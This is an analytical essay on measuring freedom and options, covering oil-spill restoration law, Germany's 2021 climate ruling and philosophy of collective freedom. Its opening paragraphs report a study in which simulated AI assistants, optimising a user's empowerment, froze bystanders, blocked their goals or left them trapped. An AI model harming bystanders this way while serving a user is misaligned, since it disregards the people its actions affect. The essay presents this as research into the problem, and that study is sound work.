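The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant could do the most. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated these movements as interference. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, which may have reduced its incentive to freeze the bystander.

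Assistants also disempowered bystanders in less direct ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. Leaving the box there counts as disempowerment because the researchers' baseline was an assistant that acted randomly, which would presumably move the box sometimes. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving it there would have caused no loss. The percentages therefore depend on the choice of baseline, as relative reachability does.

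Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation can miss this kind of harm, because a state may remain reachable through someone else's actions even when the bystander's own actions no longer make a difference. Their measure detects this loss, but like other versions of empowerment it doesn't distinguish an important option from a trivial one. The tests used simple simulated people who didn't change their behaviour in response to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would disempower bystanders.

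The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new training increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and said there was no established way to decide whom to prioritise. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take.

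Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives more weight to those who have the least, so it should give an assistant a stronger reason to free a trapped bystander. But it would also allow larger losses to the user, and their experiment involved only one person, so it provides no evidence about how large those losses would be.

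## Two legal standards: restoring a coast and protecting future freedom

Officials settling damage claims and judges reviewing statutes need a more definite standard than Sen's "similar or greater" freedom. US oil spill law contains a workable version of restoration, and in 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a version of the options standard to climate policy.

### A baseline that nobody can observe

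Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whoever is responsible for an oil spill must pay to restore the natural resources it damages. Federal, state and tribal officials, acting as trustees for the public, assess the damage and plan the restoration. The *Definitions* section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the baseline as the condition of the resources and their services "that would have existed had the incident not occurred".

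The baseline is a counterfactual, not a past state. Suppose a marsh covered 100 hectares on the day before a spill but was losing 2% of its area to erosion every year. Ten years later, the baseline is about 82 hectares, and the polluter does not owe the public the other 18. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on damage assessment, likewise distinguishes a resource's condition before a release from the condition it would be in today without the release.

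A counterfactual baseline avoids the problem that made exact restoration impossible, because time passes in both of the worlds that the trustees compare.

The disadvantage is that nobody can observe the world without the spill. Trustees can estimate it from historical records, from similar places that the oil didn't reach, or from counts such as the number of dead animals. The Coastal Response Research Center's *Lessons Learned Regulatory Requirements to Consider Baseline in NRDA Industry Experience* (2022) lists recurring disputes about such estimates, including whether to compare the site with a pristine area or with its neighbours, and whether to use a single figure or a range. If similar marshes have between 80 and 120 shrimp per square metre, and the oiled marsh has 85, the loss is 15% measured from the average of 100, but there may be no loss measured against the range, because 85 falls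 within it.

### Making up losses with equivalents

Under the rules, trustees may "restore, rehabilitate, replace, or acquire the equivalent" of what the spill damaged, so they don't have to restore the same marsh. Primary restoration returns the resources to baseline, and can consist of natural recovery alone. Compensatory restoration makes up for what the public and other wildlife lose in the meantime, so a polluter owes something even if the coast recovers completely.

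In both cases the trustees look at services, meaning what a resource does for other resources or for people. A marsh, for example, shelters fish, filters water and protects houses from storms. The eCFR's *Restoration Planning Phase* tells trustees to look first for projects that provide services of the same type and quality, and of comparable value. If there are too few of these, they should look for projects that provide services of comparable type and quality. Where they can't match services one for one, they may estimate what the lost services were worth to the public and provide something of equal value. If valuing the replacement would take too long or cost too much, they may choose a project that costs as much as the lost services were worth, in which case the standard only sets how much they must spend.

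The one-for-one method for habitats is called habitat equivalency analysis. NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995) explains how it works. NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is the US trustee for coastal and marine resources. Its formula is

Size of new habitat = discounted services lost / discounted services gained per hectare.

The unit is the hectare-year, which is the services one hectare provides in a year at baseline. Discounting gives later services less weight, on the assumption that people prefer them sooner. NOAA uses a discount rate of about 3% a year.

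Suppose oil covers 100 hectares of marsh, which lose all their services in the year of the spill, half of them in the next year and none after that. The loss is

100 + 50 / 1.03 = 148.5 hectare-years.

The trustees plan a new marsh that will provide full services for 20 years, starting in the second year after the spill. Each hectare of it provides

1/1.03² + 1/1.03³ + … + 1/1.03²¹ = 14.44 hectare-years.

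The new marsh must therefore cover 148.5 / 14.44, or about 10.3 hectares. This is much smaller than the damaged area because the old marsh recovers within two years and the new one lasts for 20. The answer changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Hectares of new marsh needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| No discounting | 7.5 |
| Discount rate of 7% | 14.8 |
| New marsh begins to provide services ten years later | 13.8 |
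| New marsh provides only half as many services per hectare | 20.6 |
| New marsh lasts forever | 4.6 |
| A fifth of the old marsh would already have eroded away | 8.2 |

In NOAA's example, 20 acres of marsh lose half their services in 2000 and recover fully by the end of 2009. Creating 2.38 acres of new marsh is enough to compensate the public for the loss. NOAA assumes the new marsh will last forever, so about 85% of its benefit comes after 2011. If a storm destroyed the new marsh in 2012, the public would have received only a small part of its compensation.

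One of NOAA's two conditions for using the method is that a single measure must capture the important differences in services between the old habitat and the new one. In its example, the measure is the density of grass shrimp, which local experts take as a sign of the marsh's general health. A single measure can miss the effect of location. A wetland that traps sediment is worth more upstream of a shellfish bed than beside a fast-flowing river, even if the vegetation is equally dense in both places.

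Second, the changes must be small enough that the value of each unit of service stays the same. NOAA gives salmon as a counterexample, because an extra pound is worth much more after a failed harvest than after a good one. Trustees can use a similar method for injuries to animals, with different units. After a spill that kills many ducks, for example, NOAA estimates the number of "lost duck-years".

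NOAA's second condition limits how the method can be applied to Return, Open and Managed, because replacing a whole civilisation is not a small change. It rules out using the scores from the discussion of capabilities to convert years in a managed society into years of today's world. On health, where today's world scores 6 and each managed society 9, a year in a managed society would count as one and a half years of today's world, and Managed would more than compensate for the loss of the present. On participation, where the scores are 6 and 1, it would count as two months.

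### The Deepwater Horizon settlement

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Six years later, a federal judge approved a settlement under which BP would pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The total included $1 billion BP had already promised for early restoration and up to $700 million to adjust the restoration work and address damage that nobody yet knew about.

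Equivalency calculations mattered most in the early restoration. BP and the trustees had to agree on how much credit the company would earn for each project, and for marshes they could express the credit in discounted service acre-years. The spill affected too many species and habitats to study individually, so for the final settlement the trustees examined a selection and drew conclusions about the rest, without calculating a separate replacement for everything the oil had harmed. Their restoration plan of February 2016 divided the money among 13 kinds of restoration and left the choice of most projects for later. More than half went to habitats, because the trustees expected healthy marshes to help many of the injured species at once.

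The baseline was disputed from the start. Unusual numbers of dolphins had begun to die in the northern Gulf shortly before the explosion, and BP used this to argue that the oil wasn't to blame. Government scientists attributed many of the later deaths to the spill. Louisiana's coast had also been losing land for decades, so the trustees had to separate the marsh destroyed by oil from what would have disappeared anyway. When BP published a report in 2015 arguing that the Gulf was recovering, the trustees called its conclusions premature. The settlement ended these disputes without a court ruling on them, so the $8.8 billion was negotiated rather than calculated by a formula.

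Another dispute was about what counts as an equivalent. Louisiana planned to spend more than $2 billion of the settlement money on a channel that would carry sediment from the Mississippi into Barataria Bay and build new marsh. But official studies predicted that the fresh water would kill many of the bay's dolphins and harm its oysters, both of which the spill had already injured. Fishers objected, while many conservation groups supported the project as the best hope for the marshes. Louisiana cancelled it in July 2025, after construction had begun. Trustees can calculate how many hectare-years a new marsh provides, but they can't use that figure to determine how many dolphins the marsh is worth.

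### How present emissions restrict later freedom

The German case began with the Climate Change Act of December 2019. It required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, and set annual limits until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to issue an ordinance in 2025. Several groups of complainants, many of them young, argued that the Act was too weak. The case is often called *Neubauer* after one complainant, the climate activist Luisa Neubauer.

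The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) upheld part of their case unanimously. Its argument has five steps:

1. Warming depends roughly on the total amount of CO₂ that people have emitted, and nobody knows how to remove CO₂ from the atmosphere on a large scale. Any limit on warming therefore implies a budget, a fixed amount that people can still emit.
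2. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the climate. Parliament has specified this duty by adopting the goal of the Paris Agreement, to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
3. When the budget runs out, the state may allow activities that emit CO₂ only if the freedom at stake outweighs climate protection. As warming increases, that freedom counts for less and less.
4. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions. Each tonne that the law allows today therefore reduces what it can allow later.
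5. Restrictions on freedom have to be proportionate, and the court applied this principle to the later restrictions while there was still time to change course. One generation may not use up most of the budget, make little effort itself and leave the next to face "radical abstinence".

The court therefore treated a law that permits emissions today as close to an interference with the complainants' freedom after 2030. It described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom".

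The court judged how serious the risk was using estimates from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of experts that advises the government. The council started from the global budgets of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and gave Germany 1.1%, its share of the world's population. This left Germany 6.7 gigatonnes of CO₂ from 2020 for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which a little over 6 would be CO₂. Less than 1 gigatonne would remain, which the court thought would barely last another year.

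But the court did not strike down the annual limits. The climate panel had stated that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower the global budget by 400 gigatonnes. Germany's share of that would be 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of its budget. The court found the budget too uncertain to serve as an exact limit, though parliament still had to take it into account. The court used the budget as evidence of a serious risk and asked whether parliament had taken precautions against that risk.

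Parliament had not done so, because the Act gave people too little guidance about what would happen after 2030. The court gave Parliament until 31 December 2022 to set out how emissions would continue to fall. Parliament had to decide the amounts itself or give the government detailed criteria for deciding them. The existing limits stayed in force in the meantime.

These early targets were meant to give people time to develop alternatives. The court gave transport as an example. If people know years ahead that transport will be allowed only a small share of emissions, companies have a reason to develop cleaner vehicles, and some people will choose jobs closer to home. The limit then restricts their freedom much less when it takes effect.

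The court held that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born don't yet have rights of their own. The successful complainants were people already alive who could expect to face restrictions after 2030. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost because Germany's later restrictions would never apply to them, although climate change would affect them. Krämer-Hoppe (2021), in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, calls the guarantee a new dimension of human rights and discusses the ruling in relation to the North-South divide.

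### What parliament and the courts did next

Parliament acted well before the deadline. The journalists Greipl and Hugo (2026) report in *Fünf Jahre Klima-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* that an amended Act took effect in August 2021. It raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, added an 88% target for 2040 and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

The government has had difficulty meeting the targets. In May 2024, a higher administrative court ordered it to add measures to its 2023 climate programme so that emissions would stay within the legal limits, according to the record of a later appeal in the legal database Omnilex (2026). The same year, parliament abolished the binding targets for separate sectors, such as transport and buildings, so only total emissions now count. Progress in electricity generation can therefore hide a lack of progress in transport.

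The government also has to correct its course only if an expert council finds two years in a row that projected emissions are too high. The council found an overshoot in 2024 but not in 2025. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), a law firm acting for complainants, points out in a July brief that another projected overshoot in 2026 could therefore trigger the duty in 2027 at the earliest.

Five environmental groups and more than 54,000 people challenged the weaker Act in September 2024. In its reply, the government defended the Act as constitutional. Presseportal's *Umweltverbände kritisieren Stellungnahme zu Klima-Verfassungsbeschwerden*, a press release from the groups, reports that the Advisory Council on the Environment thought the changes made the targets harder to reach. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research criticised the correction mechanism for covering only the current decade.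 The court had found a similar fault in the original Act, which also went no further than 2030.

In March 2026, Germany's environment agency projected that, without further measures, the country would narrowly miss its 2030 target and fall well short of its 2040 target. In July, parliament passed a law that again allows people to install oil and gas heating. Deutschlandfunk's *Nicht mit dem Klimaschutz vereinbar* (2026) reports that these systems must use a growing share of carbon-neutral fuels from 2029.

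In November 2026, the environmental group BUND announced a new constitutional complaint against that law, subsidies for gas power stations, and a law that permits underground storage of captured CO₂. According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, the government declined to comment, but the economics ministry said Germany was keeping its climate targets.

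The constitutional court has been cautious about extending its argument. In January 2026, it declined to hear a student's complaint about having to pay pension contributions without being able to expect equivalent benefits later. Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026) describes the decision as a clarification of the 2021 criteria. One relevant difference is that a later parliament can change a pension formula but can't take back CO₂. Another complaint argued that closing the last nuclear power stations used up the carbon budget too quickly. Business Panorama's *Beschwerde gegen Stopp von Atomenergie-Nutzung scheitert vor Verfassungsgericht* (2026) reports that it failed mainly on formal grounds, so the court did not settle that question.

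### Does a budget measure freedom?

A carbon budget measures how much carbon dioxide people can still emit, but not what they can do within that limit. Two countries with equal populations could each have 1 gigatonne left, even if one has electric railways, well-insulated houses and clean power stations while the other still depends on coal and petrol. People in the first country will have far more options when the budget runs out.

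In the three-policy example, the budget could produce a bad ranking. Suppose the society has 100 units of some scarce material, and Return uses 70, Open 60 and Managed 10. Managed would rank first because it leaves the most material. But its citizens can't use what is left to build great cities or settle planets, because the administration doesn't allow it.

Part of this objection has a good reply. If two situations differ only in their budgets, people with the larger budget can do everything that people with the smaller one can, and perhaps more, since nobody has to use all of it. Ranking by budget is then consistent with ranking by inclusion, and it requires no list of options. The argument fails when the situations differ in other ways. Building a railway uses up part of the budget but lets people travel without emissions later, so a country can have less budget left and still be freer.

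The court recognised this when it said that a ban on emissions would restrict freedom much less if people already had climate-neutral alternatives. It ordered parliament to publish a path partly so that people would develop them. But it didn't measure those alternatives, and its order doesn't require anyone else to. Parliament could therefore comply by writing stricter targets into the Act, even if too little changed in practice.

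People who accept the same budget can also disagree about which options to protect. BUND opposes the law on storing CO₂ because it expects the technology to prolong the use of oil and gas. Someone else could defend the law because it allows industries with no other way to avoid emissions to continue, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers some use of the technology necessary. The budget limits how much CO₂ can reach the atmosphere, but it doesn't determine whether a cement works or a long flight is the more valuable use of that amount.

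### The two standards compared

Both standards became workable when lawyers and officials replaced an ideal with something they could estimate. The table applies the four questions from the first section to the revised standards.

| | Oil spill rules | German climate order |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A coast as it would be without the spill, and no uncompensated loss | Freedom shared fairly between the present and later decades |
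| Measurable proxy | Discounted hectare-years of services | A CO₂ budget, with a planned path for emissions |
| Can some policies pass and others fail? | Yes, because trustees must state in advance what counts as success | Yes, since the limits up to 2030 passed and the lack of a later path failed |
| Can an evaluator compare any two cases? | Only if one measure suits both habitats | Yes, but only by their emissions |
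| What information does she need? | The baseline, the speed of recovery, the services and a discount rate | A temperature goal, the climate's response to CO₂ and the country's fair share |
| Does the verdict survive redescription? | Yes if she divides the area differently, but not always if she measures other services | Yes if she lists people's activities differently, but not always if she chooses another goal or share |

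Both proxies withstand the kind of redescription that defeats the counting rule. The total number of hectare-years stays the same if trustees treat one marsh as two smaller ones, and dividing "travelling" into travelling by train and travelling by car doesn't change the carbon budget. The difficult choices come earlier, when someone decides which services to measure or how much warming to accept. For example, the Advisory Council's budget of 6.7 gigatonnes was just large enough for the emissions that the 2019 Act allowed. Some of the complainants, who wanted a limit of 1.5°C, put Germany's budget at 3.465 gigatonnes, which those emissions would have far exceeded.

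That choice also determines when the budget runs out. In another brief, from March 2026, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026) cited an estimate that the world could emit only 130 gigatonnes more for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, a little over three years' emissions at the 2024 rate. The firm concluded that this budget was nearly used up. People will still have many options on the day it reaches zero. Under the court's reasoning, the state could still permit some emissions after that, but it would need a stronger justification for each. If parliament wanted to relax the temperature goal, it would have to do so openly and justify the step backwards, unless new research showed that warming was less harmful than scientists now fear.

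Future losses also count differently under the two standards. At a discount rate of 3%, a marsh's services in a hundred years count for about 5% of the same services today, so a polluter can make up for a large distant loss with a small immediate gain. The German court asked whether people after 2030 would bear an unreasonable share of the burden, without discounting their freedom in this way. It saw a reason to act early in the fact that their losses lay in the future.

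## From one person's options to humanity's

Some writers propose that humanity as a whole should keep its options open through a great change. But humanity has no equivalent of Germany's parliament, which can choose a climate policy, or of its court, which can overrule that choice. In the three-policy example, "people" can choose among futures such as great cities and settled planets. To apply the options standard to humanity, an evaluator has to work out who these people are and how they choose together.

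### Viatopia and civilizational optionality

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill asks what society should aim for while companies race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. He recommends a viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". MacAskill thinks a society can improve its position before it knows which future would be best, just as people lost in the wilderness can tell that they should climb to higher ground before they know where to go.

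MacAskill rejects two alternatives to viatopia. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have often found such designs repellent. Protopians (the term comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly) solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this approach gives them no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what the best society would be. A viatopia could take this form but doesn't have to.

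MacAskill gives a provisional list of what a viatopia might include. Some items would help a society whatever it was aiming for, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Five others would help it steer towards good futures:

- a wide variety of futures remain possible
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- better arguments win over time
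- decision-making processes help people realise what they value
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

Open options are therefore only one part of viatopia, which MacAskill defines by where society is heading. A society with fewer options can be closer to a viatopia than one with more. Suppose great cities would be the near-best future. A society that can reach all ten outcomes but picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting great cities. A society that can reach only Open's three outcomes, but debates them well enough to pick the best one 80% of the time, is much more clearly on track.

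Judging whether a society is on track requires predicting how people will choose and knowing something about which futures are nearly best. MacAskill hopes to avoid specifying the best future by focusing on general advantages such as knowledge and peace, but he doesn't say how much of each would be enough or how to weigh them against each other.

Options have a larger role in Indy Johar's Long Now essay on "civilizational optionality". He uses the term for a civilization's room for manoeuvre, including its ability to respond to unforeseen shocks, rather than for the options available today. He distinguishes this from survival, because a civilization could keep its institutions, technologies and elites while losing every alternative path. Managed fits this description, so it would do badly by Johar's standard even though it ranks first by the counting rule.

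Johar wants investors to rank projects by their "optionality delta", which combines how much a project expands future possibilities, stabilises essentials such as food and water, and reduces the chance of irreversible collapse. But he gives no units for these effects and no weights for combining them. An investor choosing between two of his examples, cooling a city by about 7.5°C and restoring degraded soil, couldn't calculate which has the larger delta. Johar also describes the downside of losing optionality as effectively infinite. Taken literally, this makes comparisons harder, because a 1% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 50% chance of one.

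Neither author supplies a freedom ranking, and both deliberately leave their definitions open. Johar argues that people must be able to revise any definition of optionality, since an institution that protected the future according to a fixed definition could restrict it instead. This caution is reasonable, but it means an official couldn't use either proposal to decide between Open and Return.

### The locked room

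Humanity consists of billions of people who mostly choose separately, so an evaluator might try to work out humanity's opportunity set from the sets of individuals. An example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen shows why this is difficult.

Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room, each able to reach a key. Anyone who takes a key to the door can leave, but the door then closes permanently on the other nine. As long as nobody leaves, any one of the prisoners is free to go, but they are not free to go together. Cohen used the example to argue that workers under capitalism are "an imprisoned class" even if each of them could leave the working class, because they couldn't all do so.

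In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt (2020) compares this room with one that everyone can leave, one after another. Counting the options shows a difference between the rooms that does not appear in each person's own set of options.

| | Cohen's room | Room that everyone can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Options for each prisoner (stay or leave) | 2 | 2 |
| Total of the individual counts | 20 | 20 |
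| Possible combinations of people leaving and staying | 11 | 1,024 |
| Can all ten leave? | No | Yes |

In Cohen's room, either nobody leaves or exactly one of the ten does, which gives 11 combinations. In the other room, each prisoner can stay or leave regardless of what the others do, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Schmidt still thinks that a society's freedom is simply the combined freedom of its members. Freedom is valuable because it is valuable for individuals, and governments have used the freedom of a collective as an excuse to restrict individuals. An evaluator who counted collective freedom separately would also have to decide which collectives matter, since a person may belong to a social class, a religious community and the group of everyone who shares her surname.

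Schmidt explains the difference between the rooms by the power prisoners have over one another. In Cohen's room, any prisoner could take away most of the others' freedom by walking out. On the republican view of freedom, this unchecked power makes the others less free even if nobody uses it.

A simpler reply would be that a person has a freedom only if everyone can exercise it at once. But John Gray pointed out that telephone users would then be unfree, because a network can't carry everyone's calls at the same time. Schmidt's explanation avoids this result, since no single subscriber has much power over anyone else's calls.

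Matthew Kramer suggests instead that leaving without trapping others is a more valuable freedom than leaving and trapping them. Schmidt replies with a case in which nine of the prisoners deserve their sentences, so trapping them would do no wrong. The tenth is innocent but can't leave for two hours, during which any of the others could trap her for life. Moral objections to leaving can't explain why she is unfree, but her dependence on the others can.

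Schmidt's approach helps an evaluator compare how free the members of two societies are, but not determine which outcomes humanity as a whole can choose. Suppose that under Open anyone may emigrate to another planet, but the ships can carry only a tenth of the population. Each person then has the option to emigrate, but humanity doesn't have the option of everyone emigrating. Humanity can also have options that no individual has, such as building a great city.

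### Options that depend on what others do

In *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting*, Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (1996) studied how to rank individuals' opportunity sets when people live together. In *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, Bervoets (2006) proposed comparing game forms instead. A game form lists what each person can do and which outcome follows from each combination of their actions. As *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes* explains, an individual in a game form can choose a strategy but can't determine the outcome alone.

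Suppose the society under Open consists of two regions, North and South, which vote on their common future. If they agree, they get the future they voted for. Otherwise, they get farming regions, because neither region can build great cities or settle planets without the other.

| | South votes for farms | South votes for cities | South votes for planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| North votes for farms | Farms | Farms | Farms |
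| North votes for cities | Farms | Cities | Farms |
| North votes for planets | Farms | Farms | Planets |

Sher defines a person's equilibrium menu as the outcomes she can achieve if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. If South votes for cities, North's menu contains cities and farms. If both vote for farms, each region's menu contains only farms, because neither can change the result alone, although together they could have any of the three futures. This is the reverse of Cohen's example, in which each prisoner could leave individually but they could not all leave together.

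A menu also depends on how people behave under the rules. In Sher's example, a community shares a bicycle. When one member wants to ride it, there is only a 1/6 chance that somebody else does too. But the bicycle is missing a third of the time, because people keep it in their rooms in case they need it later. Her menu therefore gives her a 2/3 chance of getting to each destination. If people stopped hoarding the bicycle, her chance would rise to 5/6 without any change in the rules.

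Other measures describe different aspects of a person's control over the outcome. *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* separates the outcomes a person can guarantee from those she can prevent. North can guarantee farms. It can prevent cities or planets, but it can't guarantee either.

Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, counts how many outcomes could follow from each strategy. One criterion uses the count for the most predictable strategy, and another uses the count for the least predictable. North scores 1 on the first, because a vote for farms always leads to farms, and 2 on the second, because a vote for cities or planets could lead to either of two outcomes. Lower scores are better, so a region with only one strategy and one possible outcome would score best on both. Bervoets accepts that predictability is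 only part of freedom of choice.

Rommeswinkel (2021) measures freedom by the mutual information between a player's strategies and outcomes, which researchers also use to calculate empowerment. If North is equally likely to cast each of its three votes, it has 0.92 bits of freedom when South always votes for cities and none when South always votes for farms.

These measures all describe one participant facing others. For humanity as a whole, there are no other people whose behaviour an evaluator can hold fixed. Counting every outcome that some combination of actions would produce as an option would ignore people's institutions. Two regions on the brink of war would have the same options as two that trust each other, because either pair could build great cities if both regions decided to.

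A more useful set would include only the outcomes that people can choose through the procedures they have, such as elections and treaties. Humanity then has an opportunity set, but only relative to those procedures. This supports MacAskill's decision to list coordination and good decision-making alongside open options, because without them humanity cannot choose many of the futures that are physically possible.

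### Options that someone else can take away

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, uses Roman slavery to restate the republican view. A slave was unfree however much the master allowed, because the slave had no legal protection against the master's wishes. Humanity could be in a similar position. If one company owned every launch site, people could settle other planets only as long as the company let them.

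Cote developed a measure that takes account of this. He gives each option a grade between 0 and 1 for how robustly it is available. An unavailable option gets 0. For an available option, the evaluator finds the smallest change to the world that would remove it and divides the size of that change by the size of the largest change worth considering. If the option would survive every change up to that limit, it gets 1. The simplest version of the measure adds up the grades:

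Freedom(A) = Σ m(x), summed over the options x in A,

where m(x) is the grade of option x. A slave's options have grades close to 0 because the master would only have to change his mind, even if he is very unlikely to do so. A citizen's freedom to protest in a secure democracy has a much higher grade.

Suppose the administration in Managed could easily withdraw any of the six options there, while laws and several independent powers protect the options in Open and Return.

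| Policy | Options | Grade of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Return | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Managed | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Managed came first under the counting rule but now comes last. However, near-duplicates still count, so Managed would come first again if the administration offered 22 versions of its society.

The evaluator also needs a way to measure the size of a change. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Cote derives one from judgements about what would have happened if things had been different. These judgements are vague and allow many measures, so Cote ranks one set of options above another only if all acceptable measures agree. If each of Open's options were graded 0.5 on one acceptable measure, Open would score 1.5 on that measure, and an evaluator could no longer rank Open against Return. Cote's approach also conflicts with Pattanaik and Xu's indifference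 axiom, because one person's only option can be more secure than another's.

Ian Carter and Ronen Shnayderman object that there is always a very similar possible world in which a person suddenly dies and loses every option, so all her options would be equally fragile. Cote suggests that republicans count only changes in which someone uses unchecked power. Alternatively, an evaluator could measure the range of changes that an option would survive. The second approach seems better for humanity, because a natural pandemic could destroy as many options as a dictator could.

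An evaluator could also weight options by probability. If each option under Managed had a 99% chance of remaining available, Managed would score 5.94 and still rank first. This weighting therefore doesn't reflect people's dependence on a kind master, but it can measure how likely people are to succeed when they try to use an option. Cote thinks both kinds of measure capture something important about freedom.

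Under Schmidt's account of power, an evaluator can check whether people can prevent someone from using power over them, stop its use once it has begun, or punish it afterwards. This is easier than checking the size of a hypothetical change. Cohen's prisoners can't stop or punish anyone who has left, and each can protect herself only by trapping the others. Punishment can't restore an option that is permanently lost, so the launch company should need other people's consent before it closes a site.

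### Options nobody can describe yet

Johar argues that nobody can list all possible futures, so nobody can know everything a society loses when it closes some of them. This is a problem for every measure that starts from a list of outcomes. For example, an evaluator in 1800 could not have listed antibiotics or radio.

She could still have protected the libraries and schools that later scientists needed. MacAskill similarly says a teenager can keep her options open by getting a good education, even if she has little idea what she wants to do. As with a larger carbon budget, if one policy leaves people everything another does, plus more knowledge or materials, they can reach at least as many futures, whether or not anyone can describe them.

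The same reasoning doesn't rank Open against Return. Open leaves people the means to settle planets, while Return leaves them the means to regain today's world, and each may lead to possibilities that nobody has imagined. An evaluator who wanted to include these unknown options would have to guess how many to add, and her guess could decide the ranking. Under the counting rule, Return would overtake Open if she added just two more unknown options to Return than to Open.

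### Commitments that close options

Choosing one option means giving up the others. If the society under Open settles other planets for good, it goes from three possible futures to one. A rule against ever giving up an option would therefore prevent people from choosing any. It would also rule out binding treaties and constitutional rights.

MacAskill and Johar both face this difficulty. MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, but also wants institutions that nobody can easily overturn. Johar tells institutions to avoid irreversible commitments unless strictly necessary to prevent collapse, but also wants them to keep long-term commitments. He suggests that people should be able to dissolve an institution that has outlived its usefulness. This keeps more options open, but may make the institution's promises less credible.

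Giving up an option can also improve someone else's options. Suppose North and South are heavily armed. If South will stay armed whatever happens, North can choose only between an arms race and disarming alone. If South binds itself to disarm whenever North does, North still has two options, but the second is now mutual disarmament. Sher quotes Jeremy Bentham's observation that a legislator who stops one neighbour from tying up another must restrict liberty "on one side or the other".

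For someone who values options as means, committing makes sense when waiting would lose more value than it gains. Under Open, with the three tastes equally likely, people who wait to learn their tastes can expect a value of 8.67. If they commit today, their best choice is great cities, with an average value of 6.67, so waiting gains them 2. But if delay would reduce the value of every outcome by more than about 23%, perhaps because essential materials were running out, they should commit now.

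Someone who values choice for its own sake could accept a society's decision to close some options if its members used a fair procedure to decide, but the decision would still bind later generations without their consent.

### What restoration does better

People can record a past state because it has already existed, so they can aim to restore it without listing the unknown futures it could lead to. An exact return would make those futures possible again, even the ones nobody had described. For example, people who restored a forest with all its species could discover medicines in its plants that nobody knew about when the forest disappeared.

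If people restore only part of a forest, they recover an undiscovered medicine only if they saved the plant that contains it, and they can't know which one that is. A seed bank that stores every species in the forest protects more unknown options than one that stores only useful crops. The people in charge still have to decide what to save, but they don't have to predict what later generations will do with it.

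Restoration also lets a society commit to more, because it requires only one option to stay open. The society can give up great cities and settled planets as long as it keeps the means to restore today's world. But it can't make every promise permanent. If restoring today's world includes restoring nuclear weapons, a treaty partner may doubt the society's promise to abolish them for good.

Restoration doesn't solve the problem of the locked room. After a flood, a valley may have too little farmland left for all the displaced families, so each family can return only if most of the others stay away. People can also depend on a stronger party for the means of restoration. For example, if one administration controls the only seed bank, people need its permission to restore a forest.
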